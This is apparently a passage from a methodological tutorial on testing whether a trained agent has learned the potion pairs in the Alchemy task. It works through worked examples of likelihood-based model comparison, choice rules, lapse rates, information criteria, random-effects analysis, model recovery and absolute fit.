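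Looking three steps ahead reverses the result. Orange is now worth 15 in the informed model and (15 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 4 in the uninformed one, since only one of the four possible effects opens the route. The probabilities become 0.80 and 0.57, a factor of 1.4 in favour of the informed model. So a flaw shared by both models doesn't necessarily cancel out. This kind of error didn't decide Wang and colleagues' comparison for the ideal observer, but it could decide a closer one.

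### How far ahead people look

Studies of people show how much the choice rule can affect a comparison. Zhang and Yu (2013), in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, used data from 451 people who each played 20 games with four slot machines, with 15 choices per game. They combined two assumptions about learning with several choice rules. The rule that fitted best overall is called the knowledge gradient. It acts as though the next choice were the last chance to learn something, and gives each machine the score

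estimated payout + (choices left after this one) × (expected gain in the best estimate)

Suppose the best familiar machine pays out half the time, and the player rates a new machine as if it had already shown two wins and two losses. One more win would raise the new machine's estimate to 0.6, and one more loss would lower it to 0.4. The player therefore expects the best available estimate after one try to be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, a gain of 0.05. With ten choices left, the new machine scores 0.5 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.0. The familiar machine scores about 0.5, because another try would hardly change its estimate. One-step look-ahead would give both machines the same score.

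The knowledge gradient did best in Zhang and Yu's comparison partly because they did not test the softmax rule. Guo and Yu (2019), in *Human learning and decision-making in the bandit task*, tested it with 107 students in a similar game. Softmax on the estimated payouts predicted held-out choices better than the knowledge gradient, even after they added random noise to the knowledge gradient too. (Their version of softmax raises each estimate to a power instead of using exponentials.)

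Guo and Yu also found that an assumption in one part of a model can change what the researcher infers about another part. When they modeled people as assuming fixed payouts, people appeared to adjust their expectations to each of four environments. People appeared to expect much the same low payout everywhere when the models allowed for changing payouts, and this matched what people reported when asked. In the potion test, a poor choice rule could similarly distort what the researcher infers about beliefs.

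Board games give a more direct comparison of planning depths. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play each other at tic-tac-toe and 40 unfamiliar variations on it. A model with one-step look-ahead and a softmax rule predicted their 9,892 moves better than a model that searched about five moves deep. The average difference in log-likelihood was 0.51 per move, so the one-step model gave a typical move about 1.7 times the probability. It also evaluated roughly 1/500 as many board positions.

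The deeper model also valued positions in a more sophisticated way, so depth alone may not explain the difference. Towards the end of games, deeper versions of the one-step model did about as well as the original. The players were beginners who played each game only once. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied players with more practice. Van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) reported in an earlier version of the work that planning depth rose with expertise, both in the laboratory and in a large dataset from a mobile game.

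Planning depth also varies with the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared planners that looked from one to eight steps ahead on puzzles about collecting gems. The planner that best explained people's first attempts usually looked just far enough ahead to solve the puzzle.

These results make one-step look-ahead a reasonable first model, but they don't establish how many steps ahead a model of a trained agent should look. An agent with a billion episodes of practice is not a beginner, and it may have learned to play without planning at all. A practical approach is to run the comparison at one step, then repeat it at two or three steps on a sample of episodes to check whether the same model still fits better.

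### Terms that both models should share

Deeper search takes a lot of computation, so modellers often keep one-step look-ahead and add a correction to it. An exploration bonus adds points to an action in proportion to how much information its result would provide. We can measure this information in bits, where the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. In the original potion example, green's result is certain under the informed model, so it provides no information. Yellow has a 50% chance of leaving the stone unchanged and a 25% chance of each of two visible changes, so its result provides 1.5 bits. Under the uninformed model, green and yellow each provide about 1.9 bits.

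Both models use the same formula, with the same number of points per bit, but each computes the bits from its own beliefs. The bonus therefore differs between them, as it should. If the researcher gave only the informed model a bonus, that model could fit the agent's choices better simply because the agent tends to experiment.

A habit term accounts for tendencies unrelated to value. It adds a constant κ to βV(a) for any action that repeats the previous one, such as using the same colour again. A κ of 0.5 multiplies the odds of repeating by about 1.65. A second habit term is worth including in this test because an agent might tend to use green straight after red, whatever red has just done. When red has lowered a stone's value, this habit looks like knowledge of the pairs. When red has raised a stone to +15, an agent that knows the pairs should avoid green, but the habit would still make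 green more likely. If both models include this term, the comparison relies on whether the agent's use of green depends on what red did.

A lapse rate, the fraction of choices a model makes at random, stops a few accidental choices from deciding the result. With β at 1 instead of 0.1, the informed model gives yellow a probability of about 0.0000003 in the potion example, and the uninformed model gives it 0.47. A single choice of yellow would favour the uninformed model by about 1.5 million to 1. With a lapse rate of 5% in both models, every option gets a probability of at least 0.017, and the same choice favours the uninformed model by only about 28 to 1.

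Ostwald and colleagues keep such slips in a separate part of the model, which makes it easy to use the same lapse rule in both models without changing their beliefs or values. A high lapse rate brings the two models' predictions closer together, so each choice gives weaker evidence. At a rate of 50%, with β back at 0.1, the informed model gives green a probability of 0.507 and the uninformed model gives it 0.344, so choosing green favours the informed model by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.9.

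## Collecting choices and comparing the likelihoods

Most of an agent's choices in Alchemy provide almost no evidence about whether it has learned the pairs, because the informed and uninformed models give them nearly the same probability. A thousand such choices can leave the comparison undecided, while a few dozen to which the models give clearly different probabilities may be enough to settle it. It is therefore useful to estimate how much evidence a choice should provide before collecting any.

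### How much evidence a choice provides

Suppose the agent chooses exactly as the informed model predicts. Write p(a) for the probability that the informed model gives to action a and q(a) for the probability that the uninformed model gives it. Each choice then adds, on average, this much to the informed model's lead in log-likelihood:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise.

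In the potion example with β at 0.1, choosing green adds 0.65 to the informed model's lead, choosing yellow subtracts 0.85, and leaving the stone alone subtracts 0.55. If the agent chooses as the informed model predicts, that lead grows on average by 0.680 × 0.65 − 0.152 × 0.85 − 0.168 × 0.55 = 0.22 per choice. If the agent chooses as the uninformed model predicts, the uninformed model's lead grows on average by 0.23 per choice.

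Repeating the calculation for other situations shows how quickly the evidence disappears. In each case, the uninformed model has the one-to-one prior and β is 0.1.

| Situation | Options | Expected lead per choice |
|---|---|---|
| First dip of the episode | Any potions | 0 |
| Red has lowered a stone from +15 to +1 | Green, yellow, leave | 0.22 |
| Red has lowered a stone from +15 to +1 | Green, leave | 0.14 |
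| The same, and the player also knows yellow, orange and pink | Green, leave | 0.06 |
| The same, and the player knows every colour except green | Green, leave | 0 |
| Red has raised a stone to +15 | Green, leave | 0.03 |

In the last row, both models predict that the player will leave the +15 stone alone. A player who knows the pairs can be certain that green would ruin it, and a player who doesn't know them would still expect any new potion to do a +15 stone more harm than good.

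These figures give a rough sample size. A lead of 3.0 log units corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1. Reaching that lead takes about 14 choices on average at 0.22 log units per choice, and over 100 at 0.03. Chance can make a single record differ a good deal from the average. If an agent chose exactly as the informed model predicts, its record would still favour the uninformed model 16% of the time after ten choices that average 0.22 log units each, and about 1% of the time after fifty.

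A real agent matches neither model exactly. If it picks action a with probability r(a), the informed model's expected lead per choice is D(r‖q) − D(r‖p). The comparison favours the model whose predictions are closer to the agent's behaviour, even if both models predict it poorly.

### Finding and creating diagnostic choices

The simplest way to find diagnostic choices is to let the agent play normally, run both models on the record, and calculate the divergence between their predictions at every step. The researcher can then report the comparison for the whole record and for the steps where the divergence exceeds a threshold. The researcher must select those steps using only the two models' predictions. If the selection also depended on what the agent chose, the researcher could keep the choices that favor one model.

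Ordinary play may contain few steps where the two models' predictions differ. If one choice in twenty adds 0.22 to the lead and the rest add nothing, the average gain is 0.011 per choice, and a lead of 3.0 takes about 270 choices. A researcher can avoid this by placing an artificial agent directly in the situations of interest, which is much harder to do with a person.

An agent that hasn't seen what red does in this episode can't infer anything about green, so it first needs an opening in which red lowers a stone. The researcher can take the opening from a game the agent played by itself, save the network's memory state at that point, and continue from the saved copy with several different sets of potions. Alternatively, the researcher can force the opening moves. The researcher should then update both models' beliefs with the results of those moves but leave the moves out of the likelihoods,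 since the agent didn't choose them. If the agent would never have played the forced opening by itself, its later choices may be unlike its normal behaviour.

A computer can search for good situations as well. Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, describe a system that designs experiments for telling apart models of reward learning. An agent repeatedly picks one of several options, and the design is a grid that fixes in advance whether each option would pay out on each round. To score a grid, the system simulates choices from every model, then calculates how much more probable each model makes its own simulated choices than the other models do. For two models the score is

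score = ½ [(ℓ₁₁ − ℓ₁₂) + (ℓ₂₂ − ℓ₂₁)]

where ℓ₁₂ is the average log-likelihood that model 2 gives to choices simulated from model 1. Each bracket estimates a Kullback–Leibler divergence over the whole experiment. The single potion choice above would score (0.22 + 0.23) / 2, or about 0.23.

The search starts from a random grid. It flips one payout at a time and keeps the change if the score rises, stopping when a full pass through the grid brings no improvement. Any one search can get stuck, so the procedure repeats this from 128 random starting points and uses fresh simulations to pick the best of the resulting grids.

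Some of the resulting designs would be hard to think of by hand. To separate a learner that adjusts its expectations quickly from a slower one, the search produced long blocks in which first one option gave rewards, then both, then the other, interrupted by a single missing reward. This missing reward, which appeared in all ten runs of the search, made the faster learner change its choices abruptly while the slower one hardly reacted.

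In the full system, the models are small neural networks that the program retrains after each experiment. Éltető and colleagues tested the system on two simulated learning agents. After 100 designed experiments, the system's models predicted new behaviour almost as well as models trained on 1,000 random experiments, and they had the correct internal structure in all eight runs for each agent. Both agents had known rules, so the results don't show how many experiments the method would save on an agent whose rules are unknown.

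The same approach would suit the potion test, with chemistries and sets of potions in place of payout grids. The designs would have to obey the rules of the game, or the agent would face situations it never met in training. Relying on two models to choose the data is also risky. Éltető and colleagues cite earlier work in which random experiments beat designed ones because the assumed models were wrong and led the search to unhelpful cases. Keeping a sample of ordinary play is a sensible precaution.

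### Ten choices and four answers

Suppose a researcher puts the agent in the original potion situation in ten episodes. The agent uses the green potion seven times and the yellow potion three times, and never leaves the stone alone. The result of the comparison depends heavily on the inverse temperature, β, and on which choices the models have to predict.

| Comparison | Informed | Uninformed | Leader |
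|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 in both models | −8.35 | −10.36 | Informed, by 2.0 |
| β = 0.5 in both models | −22.51 | −8.62 | Uninformed, by 13.9 |
| β fitted separately | −8.35 | −6.93 | Uninformed, by 1.4 |
| β fitted separately, only which potion | −6.11 | −6.93 | Informed, by 0.82 |

With β at 0.1, the informed model gives green a probability of 0.680, close to the 70% of choices that went to green. Its log-likelihood is 7 × log 0.680 + 3 × log 0.152 = −8.35. The uninformed model gives each potion a probability of 0.355, so its log-likelihood is 10 × log 0.355 = −10.36. The informed model's log-likelihood is 2.0 higher, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 7.5 to 1.

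Raising β to 0.5 makes the informed model give green a probability close to 1. It gives yellow a probability of only 0.0006, so each of the three yellow choices lowers its log-likelihood by 7.5. The uninformed model still gives each potion a probability of 0.42, so each choice lowers its log-likelihood by only 0.86. The likelihood ratio is about a million to one against an informed agent that makes almost no mistakes, but this is far from showing that the agent hasn't learned the pairs.

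A 5% lapse rate in both models cuts the uninformed model's lead from 13.9 to 3.7. Guo, Roelofs and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, found that a few unusual choices can also impair parameter estimation. Outliers in as few as 5% of trials could make real differences between experimental conditions hard to detect, and fitting methods less sensitive to outliers recovered the parameters much better.

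Researchers usually fit β to the agent's choices by maximum likelihood rather than picking it arbitrarily. The informed model's best value is 0.103, and fitting barely changes its log-likelihood. The uninformed model's log-likelihood keeps increasing as β rises. In the limit, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each potion and zero to leaving the stone. Its log-likelihood is then 10 × log 0.5 = −6.93, so it now exceeds the informed model's by 1.4.

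This reversal comes mostly from the choice between using a potion and leaving the stone alone, not the choice between green and yellow. The informed model assigns a value of 1 to leaving the stone and 0 to using yellow. For any β above zero, it therefore gives leaving a higher probability than yellow, although the agent used yellow three times and never left the stone alone. The uninformed model assigns both potions a value of 3. It has the higher likelihood because it can predict that the agent always uses a potion. An agent with a general preference for using potions would do the same whether or not it had learned the pairs.

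More data would make this worse. With 100 choices in the same proportions, the uninformed model's lead in log-likelihood would grow from 1.4 to 14, which is a likelihood ratio of over a million to one.

One remedy is to ask only which potion the agent used, given that it used one. Under the softmax rule, the value of leaving then drops out:

P(green | green or yellow) = exp(βV(green)) / [exp(βV(green)) + exp(βV(yellow))]

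The informed model can now exactly match how often the agent chose green. With β at 0.056, it gives green a probability of 0.7, and its log-likelihood is 7 × log 0.7 + 3 × log 0.3 = −6.11. The uninformed model gives each potion a probability of 0.5 whatever its β, so its log-likelihood stays at −6.93. The difference of 0.82 is a likelihood ratio of 2.3 to 1 in favor of the informed model. If the agent chose green in 70 of 100 choices, the difference would be 8.2, a ratio of about 3,700 to 1.

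Another remedy is to keep all three options but give both models an extra parameter, a fixed bonus for using any potion. Once fitted, the bonus accounts for the fact that the agent never leaves the stone alone, and the informed model again leads by 0.82. The agreement between the two methods supports the explanation for the reversal. The researcher should still choose the method before seeing which model it favours, because in this example someone could get either answer by choosing a different row of the table.

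### Getting a usable value of β

Fitting β works badly when the choices contain little information about it. In *On State Representations and Behavioural Modelling Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Siljebråt (2022) simulated learners choosing between two options, then tried to recover each learner's β from its choices. High values were hard to recover because, once one option is clearly better and the agent nearly always takes it, a β of 10 and a β of 20 predict almost the same choices. When the two options were rewarded equally often, choices were more varied and the estimates improved.

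The limits on β matter for the same reason. Siljebråt raised the upper limit from 5 to 20 in the software package he used. In the potion example, limiting β to 1 would reduce the uninformed model's log-likelihood from −6.93 to −7.59. Both models should have the same limits, and a fitted value at the limit suggests that the choices don't determine β well.

A researcher can also estimate β from choices on which the two models agree, then use that value for both models on the diagnostic choices. Suppose the agent knows that a potion raises a certain stone from −1 to +1, and in 55% of cases it uses the potion rather than leaving the stone as it is. Both models give the two options values of +1 and −1, a difference of 2, so β is log(0.55 / 0.45) / 2, or 0.10. This estimate would justify the first row of the table. The method assumes that the agent is as consistent when it relies on inference as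 when it relies on something it has seen, which may not be true.

### Allowing for flexibility

A model with more adjustable parameters can fit a record better merely because it can bend to fit accidents in it. Several standard measures correct for this. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both start from the best log-likelihood a model can reach, log L, and add a penalty for its k fitted parameters:

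AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

Here n is the number of choices, and the model with the lower score is preferred. AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict new choices of the same kind. BIC roughly approximates a Bayesian comparison, and its penalty is larger than AIC's when there are eight or more choices.

Cross-validation measures prediction directly. The researcher fits β on part of the record and uses it to calculate the log-likelihood of the rest. Holding out whole episodes is best because choices within an episode often resemble each other, so testing a model on an episode it was fitted to overstates how well it predicts.

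A Bayes factor is the ratio of the two models' average likelihoods. In place of the best β, it uses every β in some range, weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand:

Bayes factor = ∫ L(β) π(β) dβ for the informed model / the same integral for the uninformed model

π(β) is the prior for β. Siljebråt points out that the likelihood ratio is the special case in which each model uses only its best parameter value. On the scale he uses, a Bayes factor below 3 is not worth more than a bare mention, 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong and above 150 is very strong.

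The informed and uninformed models normally have the same number of parameters, so their AIC and BIC penalties cancel. With all three options included, the uninformed model's lead of 1.4 is the same with or without the penalties. The penalties still cancel if the same lapse rate or habit term is added to both models.

Models with the same number of parameters can still differ in flexibility. In the comparison of green with yellow, β has no effect on the uninformed model's predictions, but varying it in the informed model can produce any probability of green from 0.5 upwards. At β = 0 the two models make the same predictions, so the informed model can never fit worse than the uninformed one. It would often fit slightly better even if the agent picked potions at random. A fair comparison therefore counts one effective parameter for the informed model and none for the uninformed one.

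The table shows the informed model's lead after this correction, in log units. A negative number means the uninformed model leads. For AIC and BIC, the table gives half the difference between the two models' scores, which puts them on the same scale as the other measures. The cross-validation leaves out one choice at a time and treats each choice as coming from its own episode. The Bayes factor uses a uniform prior on β from 0 to 0.5.

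| Measure | 7 of 10 green | 70 of 100 green |
|---|---|---|
| Best log-likelihood, no correction | 0.82 | 8.2 |
| AIC | −0.18 | 7.2 |
| BIC | −0.33 | 5.9 |
| Cross-validation | −0.42 | 7.2 |
| Log Bayes factor | −0.71 | 5.6 |

After ten choices, every correction reverses the result, but none of the leads is large enough to mean much. After 100 choices, all five measures clearly favour the informed model. Kolossa and Kopp (2016), in *Mind the Noise When Identifying Computational Models of Cognition from Brain Activity*, found the same pattern in simulated brain signals. With very few data points, the simplest of their four models generally beat the one that produced the data. With few data points, the comparison could also pick the wrong model when two models made closely correlated predictions, as happens with undiagnostic choices.

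The Bayes factor depends on the range of β. If the range were 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 0.5, most of the values averaged for the informed model would predict green almost every time, and the model's lead after 100 choices would fall from 5.6 to 3.3. Researchers who report a Bayes factor should state the range they used and try at least one other.

In Siljebråt's simulations, the methods that most often identified the correct model used maximum likelihood rather than the more elaborate Bayesian inference. For two models that differ only in their prior over chemistries, the log-likelihood on held-out episodes is a good main result to report, because computing it requires no parameter count and no prior for β.

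Trying many versions of each model, for example with several priors and with and without a habit term, creates a different problem. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019) describes model dilution, in which the probability assigned to even the best model falls as the number of candidates grows. The potion test needs only the total probability of the informed versions and that of the uninformed versions. If each informed version has an uninformed partner, neither group gets a higher total just by having more versions.

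### Reading an agent's probabilities

Cognitive scientists have to estimate a person's tendencies from the choices the person makes. Many artificial agents, including those trained with VMPO, compute a probability for every action before picking one, and anyone with access to the network can read these numbers. The researcher can then replace the log-probability of a single choice with its exact average:

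expected log-likelihood = Σ r(a) log p(a)

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.70 to green, 0.30 to yellow and zero to leaving the stone. In the comparison of green with yellow, reading these probabilities once gives the informed model an average lead of 0.082 per choice, a tenth of the total lead from the ten choices. This average has no sampling error, because it is the one the researcher would get by placing the agent in that exact situation an unlimited number of times. The researcher still needs many different situations, because the agent may behave differently with other stones or colours.

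A greedy agent's repeated choices in the same situation should count as one observation, because the agent always takes the action with the highest probability. In ten visits to the same situation, the network above would choose green ten times. Counting these choices separately would put the informed model ahead by up to 6.9 in log-likelihood, since its fitted probability for green could rise to 1 while the uninformed model's stayed at 0.5. Counting them as one observation gives a lead of at most 0.69.

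The variety has to come from the task instead. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, studied four language models with their randomness setting at zero, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. They ran each combination of model, task and prompt style 30 times, assigning new letters to the slot machines and shuffling their order in the prompt on every run. This produced 1,200 runs that differed from one another.

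Hayes and colleagues then fitted eight learning models with a softmax rule and compared them by BIC. The average β was about 20 in the learning phase and 11 in a later test, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. If the language models weren't choosing at random, these values measure how far their choices departed from the simple learning models' predictions, rather than randomness in the language models. Ostwald and colleagues likewise treat the random errors in their models as the researcher's uncertainty about the agent.

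Some of the departures were systematic. Hayes and colleagues included a term for favouring the first machine in the prompt, and its average value was 1.18. If two machines had equal value, the first would then be 3.2 times as likely to be chosen as the second. An agent that picks from a fixed menu of 40 actions, as in the symbolic version of Alchemy, could similarly favour certain positions in the menu.

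### When choices are almost free

*Power contours* (2019) is a useful starting point for choosing a sample size in studies of people. It examines how the chance of detecting an effect depends on the number of participants and the number of trials each completes. More trials help a great deal when a person's responses vary widely from trial to trial. But people get tired, and a laboratory may get only a few hundred choices from each.

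A trained network can play a million games overnight, which makes sampling error and the parameter penalties negligible. With 100,000 choices between green and yellow in the same 70 to 30 proportion, the BIC penalty is 5.8 log units, against an uncorrected lead of over 8,000. Extra data cannot reduce errors in the models' assumptions, however. It also helps to report the average lead per choice, because a large total can come from a small difference on each choice. Here the average is 0.082, which means that the informed model gave a typical choice a probability only about 9% higher than the other model did.

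Researchers should also avoid treating every choice as independent when they calculate a margin of error, because an agent that misreads one stone may make related choices for the rest of the episode. A simple solution is to add up each model's log-likelihood within each episode, then measure how much the difference between the two totals varies across episodes.

### How many agents to train

Training starts from random settings and uses randomly generated games, so two networks trained in the same way may learn different rules. We need many choices from one agent to show that it uses the pairs. To show that the training method teaches the pairs, we need several separately trained copies, and the sample size is the number of copies, however many games each copy plays.

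Suppose a researcher trains five copies of the agent. The uninformed model leads by 3 log units on each of four copies, and the informed model leads by 30 on the fifth. Adding up the log-likelihoods puts the informed model ahead by 18 log units, a likelihood ratio of about 66 million to one, although it fits only one of the five copies better.

The sum is misleading because it assumes that a single model describes every copy. Statisticians call this a fixed-effects comparison. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, a study of how people learn from advice, rejected that assumption because its participants differed in how they approached the task. It used a random-effects method that Stephan and colleagues introduced in 2009, which allows each participant to follow a different model and estimates how common each model is in the population.

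For two models the calculation is short. Let f be the share of all possible copies that the informed model describes, and let Bᵢ be the ratio of the informed model's average likelihood to the uninformed model's for copy i. If every value of f is equally likely beforehand, then after the data

probability of f ∝ (f B₁ + 1 − f) × (f B₂ + 1 − f) × ... × (f B₅ + 1 − f)

Treating the five leads as log Bayes factors gives an estimate that 30% of copies are informed. A copy with a lead of 30 now counts as only one clearly informed copy.

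Researchers often summarise such results with an exceedance probability. *VBA*, a paper on a software package for these analyses, defines this as the probability that one model is more common than all the others. In this example it is 87% for the uninformed model. A stricter version, the protected exceedance probability, also allows for the possibility that the models are equally common and any difference is due to chance. If we give that possibility a prior probability of 50%, the 87% drops to 68%.

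With five copies, playing more games can't make the result much more certain. Even if all five were clearly informed, the exceedance probability would be 98% and the protected exceedance probability 91%.

The number of copies needed depends on how reliably the method teaches the rule. The table shows how often a study would reach an exceedance probability of at least 95% for the informed model, assuming the researcher can classify each copy without error.

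| Copies trained | 80% of copies learn the pairs | 60% of copies learn the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 68% | 17% |
| 20 | 91% | 25% |

Psychologists are debating a related issue in studies of people. In 2025 Piray published a method for calculating the chance that this type of model comparison detects a real difference, and concluded that about 60–80% of computational modelling studies had too few participants. He also warned that fixed-effects comparisons can produce extremely high rates of false positives.

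Two commentaries dispute the analysis. *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies* objects that the 60–80% figure depends on how strongly the population favours one model, and that Piray's article did little to justify or vary this assumption. In the potion table, for example, twenty copies are plenty if 80% of them learn the pairs but far too few if 60% do. *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection* argues that some of his assumptions understate the studies' power and others overstate it, and that similar problems may affect his simulations of fixed-effects comparisons. Neither abstract disputes that sample size needs attention, and the first says explicitly that it isn't defending the studies as large enough.

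Training twenty copies of a large network may cost too much. The researcher can then test one copy thoroughly and limit the claim to that copy. Once that copy's result is clear, any remaining money is better spent on training a few more copies than on collecting more games from the first.

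## Checking that the comparison can give the right answer

One model wins whenever the two likelihoods differ, even if both models predict the agent badly. In Alchemy, the uninformed model won on the random heuristic's choices, although the heuristic has no beliefs about potions. Wilson and Collins warn that the comparison ranks only the models that someone thought to include. Five checks help show how far to trust a win. The first two need no data from the agent, so it makes sense to run them before collecting any.

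### Model recovery

Model recovery means simulating choices from each model and checking that the comparison selects the model that generated them. The researcher picks a value of β, simulates choices from the informed model, fits both models to those choices as if their source were unknown, and records which model the comparison selects. After a few hundred repetitions, the researcher does the same with the uninformed model. A confusion table then shows how often the comparison selected each model when the choices came from the informed model and when they came from the uninformed one.

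Suppose each record contains 20 choices between green and yellow, all made after red has lowered a stone from +15 to +1. The informed model's β is 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1, with equal probability. The informed model wins if its log-likelihood is more than 1 unit higher than the other model's, where 1 unit is the AIC correction for its one effective parameter. This requires at least 14 green choices. With only two options, the binomial formula gives the probabilities without simulation. The table is only an illustration, since a real one would come from simulated episodes of the whole game.

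| Model that made the choices | Informed wins | Uninformed wins |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 55% | 45% |
| Uninformed | 6% | 94% |

A perfect comparison would have 100% in the top left and bottom right cells. This one misses almost half of the informed records, and the miss rate depends heavily on β. The informed model wins on 94% of its own records when β is 0.1, 53% when β is 0.05 and only 18% when β is 0.02.

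The table gives the probability of a verdict when we know which model made the choices. With a real agent we know the verdict and want the probability that it is right, which we can get from Bayes' rule. If the two models are equally likely beforehand, then

P(informed | informed wins) = (0.5 × 0.55) / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.06) = 0.90

P(uninformed | uninformed wins) = (0.5 × 0.94) / (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.68

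So the comparison misses many informed agents, but when it picks the informed model, it is usually right. Wilson and Collins found a more extreme case among five models of a slot-machine task. Their comparison picked the most complex model for only 30% of the records that model had generated, but 97% of its picks of that model were correct. It picked the random-choice model for all of the records that model had generated, but also for many records from the other models, so only 54% of those picks were correct.

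These probabilities also depend on what share of agents learn the pairs. If only one in ten does, then in the potion example the conclusion is right about half the time when the informed model wins and about 95% of the time when the uninformed model wins.

Longer records make the comparison more accurate. With 100 choices per record, the informed model wins on 83% of the records it generated and on 7% of those the uninformed model generated. Using BIC instead of AIC changes these figures to 74% and 2%, so the researcher has to decide which mistake matters more. *The Consistency of Prior Movements Shapes Locomotor Use-Dependent Learning*, a study of how people adapt their walking, chose between the two measures by simulating each of its two models 1,000 times per condition, and found that BIC told the models apart less well than AIC.

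The simulated values of β should match those fitted to the agent, because successful recovery at β = 0.1 is little evidence that recovery would work for an agent whose fitted β is 0.02. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, for example, simulated 12 models with parameters estimated from its participants. Before any data exist, the researcher can try a broad range of values, as *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* did with 200 virtual participants per model. A stricter test deliberately uses values that make the competing models hardest to tell apart. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* chose values at which its models' predictions correlated at about 0.93, so that its recovery test would be conservative.

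### Reference agents that break the assumptions

In a recovery test, one of the two models generates the choices, so the test can't reveal whether both models misdescribe a real agent. For this reason, Wilson and Collins describe successful recovery of a model's parameters as a best-case scenario. A real agent may plan further ahead than either model or follow habits that neither includes. The next check is therefore to run the comparison on reference agents that violate the models' assumptions in known ways.

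Alchemy's ideal observer and random heuristic were extreme cases. A more informative set would include agents that plan several steps ahead, with and without the pairs, and an agent that follows a fixed habit.

The planner that knows the pairs can fail the test. In the earlier example where the route to +15 begins with orange, a planner that looks three steps ahead usually chooses orange, which is slightly less likely under the informed model than under the uninformed one. At a β of 0.1, each of the planner's choices adds an average of 0.034 to the uninformed model's lead, so after 100 choices the comparison favours the wrong model by about 30 to 1. Refitting β doesn't fix this. Leaving the stone alone has the highest value in both models, so the best fit to the planner's choices is β = 0, where the models tie.

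An agent might have a habit of using green after red. When it chooses between green and yellow, it picks green 80% of the time, regardless of what red just did. If every recorded choice follows a red potion that lowered a stone, the informed model fits this agent very well. After 100 choices, it leads the other model by 19 log units, although the agent has not learned what either potion does.

Each reference agent was written to break a particular assumption, so when one gets the wrong verdict, the researcher knows which assumption caused it. To address the planner's result, the researcher needs to use a deeper search or leave out situations that require several steps. To address the habit agent's result, the researcher needs to use more varied situations, including some where red has raised a stone.

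### Absolute fit

Even if the comparison gives the right answer for every reference agent, both models may describe the trained agent poorly. To check this, we need to know how well each model predicts the trained agent's choices in absolute terms, which requires a lower and an upper reference point.

Random choice provides the lower one. A model that gives green, yellow and leaving the stone alone a probability of 1/3 each has a log-likelihood of 10 × log(1/3) = −10.99 on the earlier record of seven green and three yellow choices. Models are easier to compare by the typical probability they gave to a choice, which is the exponential of the average log-likelihood. With β at 0.1, this is 0.43 for the informed model and 0.35 for the uninformed one. Random choice gives 0.33, so the uninformed model is hardly better.

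The upper reference point is harder to find. If an agent's choices are partly random, no model can give all of them a probability of 1. Wilson and Collins warn that the average likelihood is of limited use when nobody knows the best possible value.

This problem disappears when the researcher can read an artificial agent's action probabilities, because no model can predict the agent's choices better on average than those probabilities do. If they are 0.7 for green and 0.3 for yellow, the highest possible average log-likelihood is 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3 = −0.61, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.54. The informed model's 0.43 is about halfway between random choice and this maximum.

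When only the choices are available, the researcher can estimate the ceiling by training a flexible neural network to predict them. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) did this with 617,871 choices by 862 people. On each round, participants picked one of four options whose payouts drifted over time. Eckstein and colleagues compared many versions of the classic model, in which people gradually adjust their estimate of each option's value. They trained a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one round to the next, to predict the same choices, and built three hybrid models between the two. The table shows the typical probability each model gave to the choices of people it had not been fitted to.

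| Model | Typical probability |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| Best classic model | 60.6% |
| Classic structure, with update rules learned by networks | 60.8% |
| The same, with access to the values of all four options | 65.4% |
| The same, with a flexible memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Recurrent network | 68.3% |

The best classic model outperformed the alternatives and was far better than chance, but it was much worse than the recurrent network. In the hybrid models, letting networks learn the update rules made no significant difference, so the form of the equations wasn't the main problem. Giving the model a richer memory made it perform as well as the recurrent network.

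The same approach could diagnose a poor fit in the potion test. The researcher could replace the one-step value calculation with a small network while keeping the beliefs unchanged, then do the same with the choice rule, and see which replacement corrects the fit. If the cause is a tendency unrelated to the pairs, both models need a term for it. Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a preference for one side and found that adding a term for this preference made the estimates of β and the learning rate much more accurate.

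A network's score only estimates the ceiling, and it can be too low if the network has too little data. Eckstein and colleagues found that their network's advantage over the classic model grew with the size of the training set. They also note that part of a network's advantage may come from recognizing differences between people, which isn't a concern with a single frozen agent.

It takes less work to measure how well one half of the data predicts the other. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. By comparing the two halves of the responses, they estimated that a perfect model could explain 80% of the variation in the average answers. Their best model explained 66%, which is 83% of the estimated maximum.

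No fixed score separates a good fit from a bad one, but the winning model's lead can be compared with its distance from the ceiling. If the informed model leads by 0.01 log units per choice but falls 0.12 short of the ceiling, both models fall short by much more than they differ from each other. Modelling even part of the behaviour they miss could change which model wins.

### Simulating the fitted models

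A high likelihood doesn't guarantee that a model would behave like the agent in a simulation. When we score a model, we give it the agent's actual history before each prediction. In a simulation, the history comes from the model's own earlier choices and their results.

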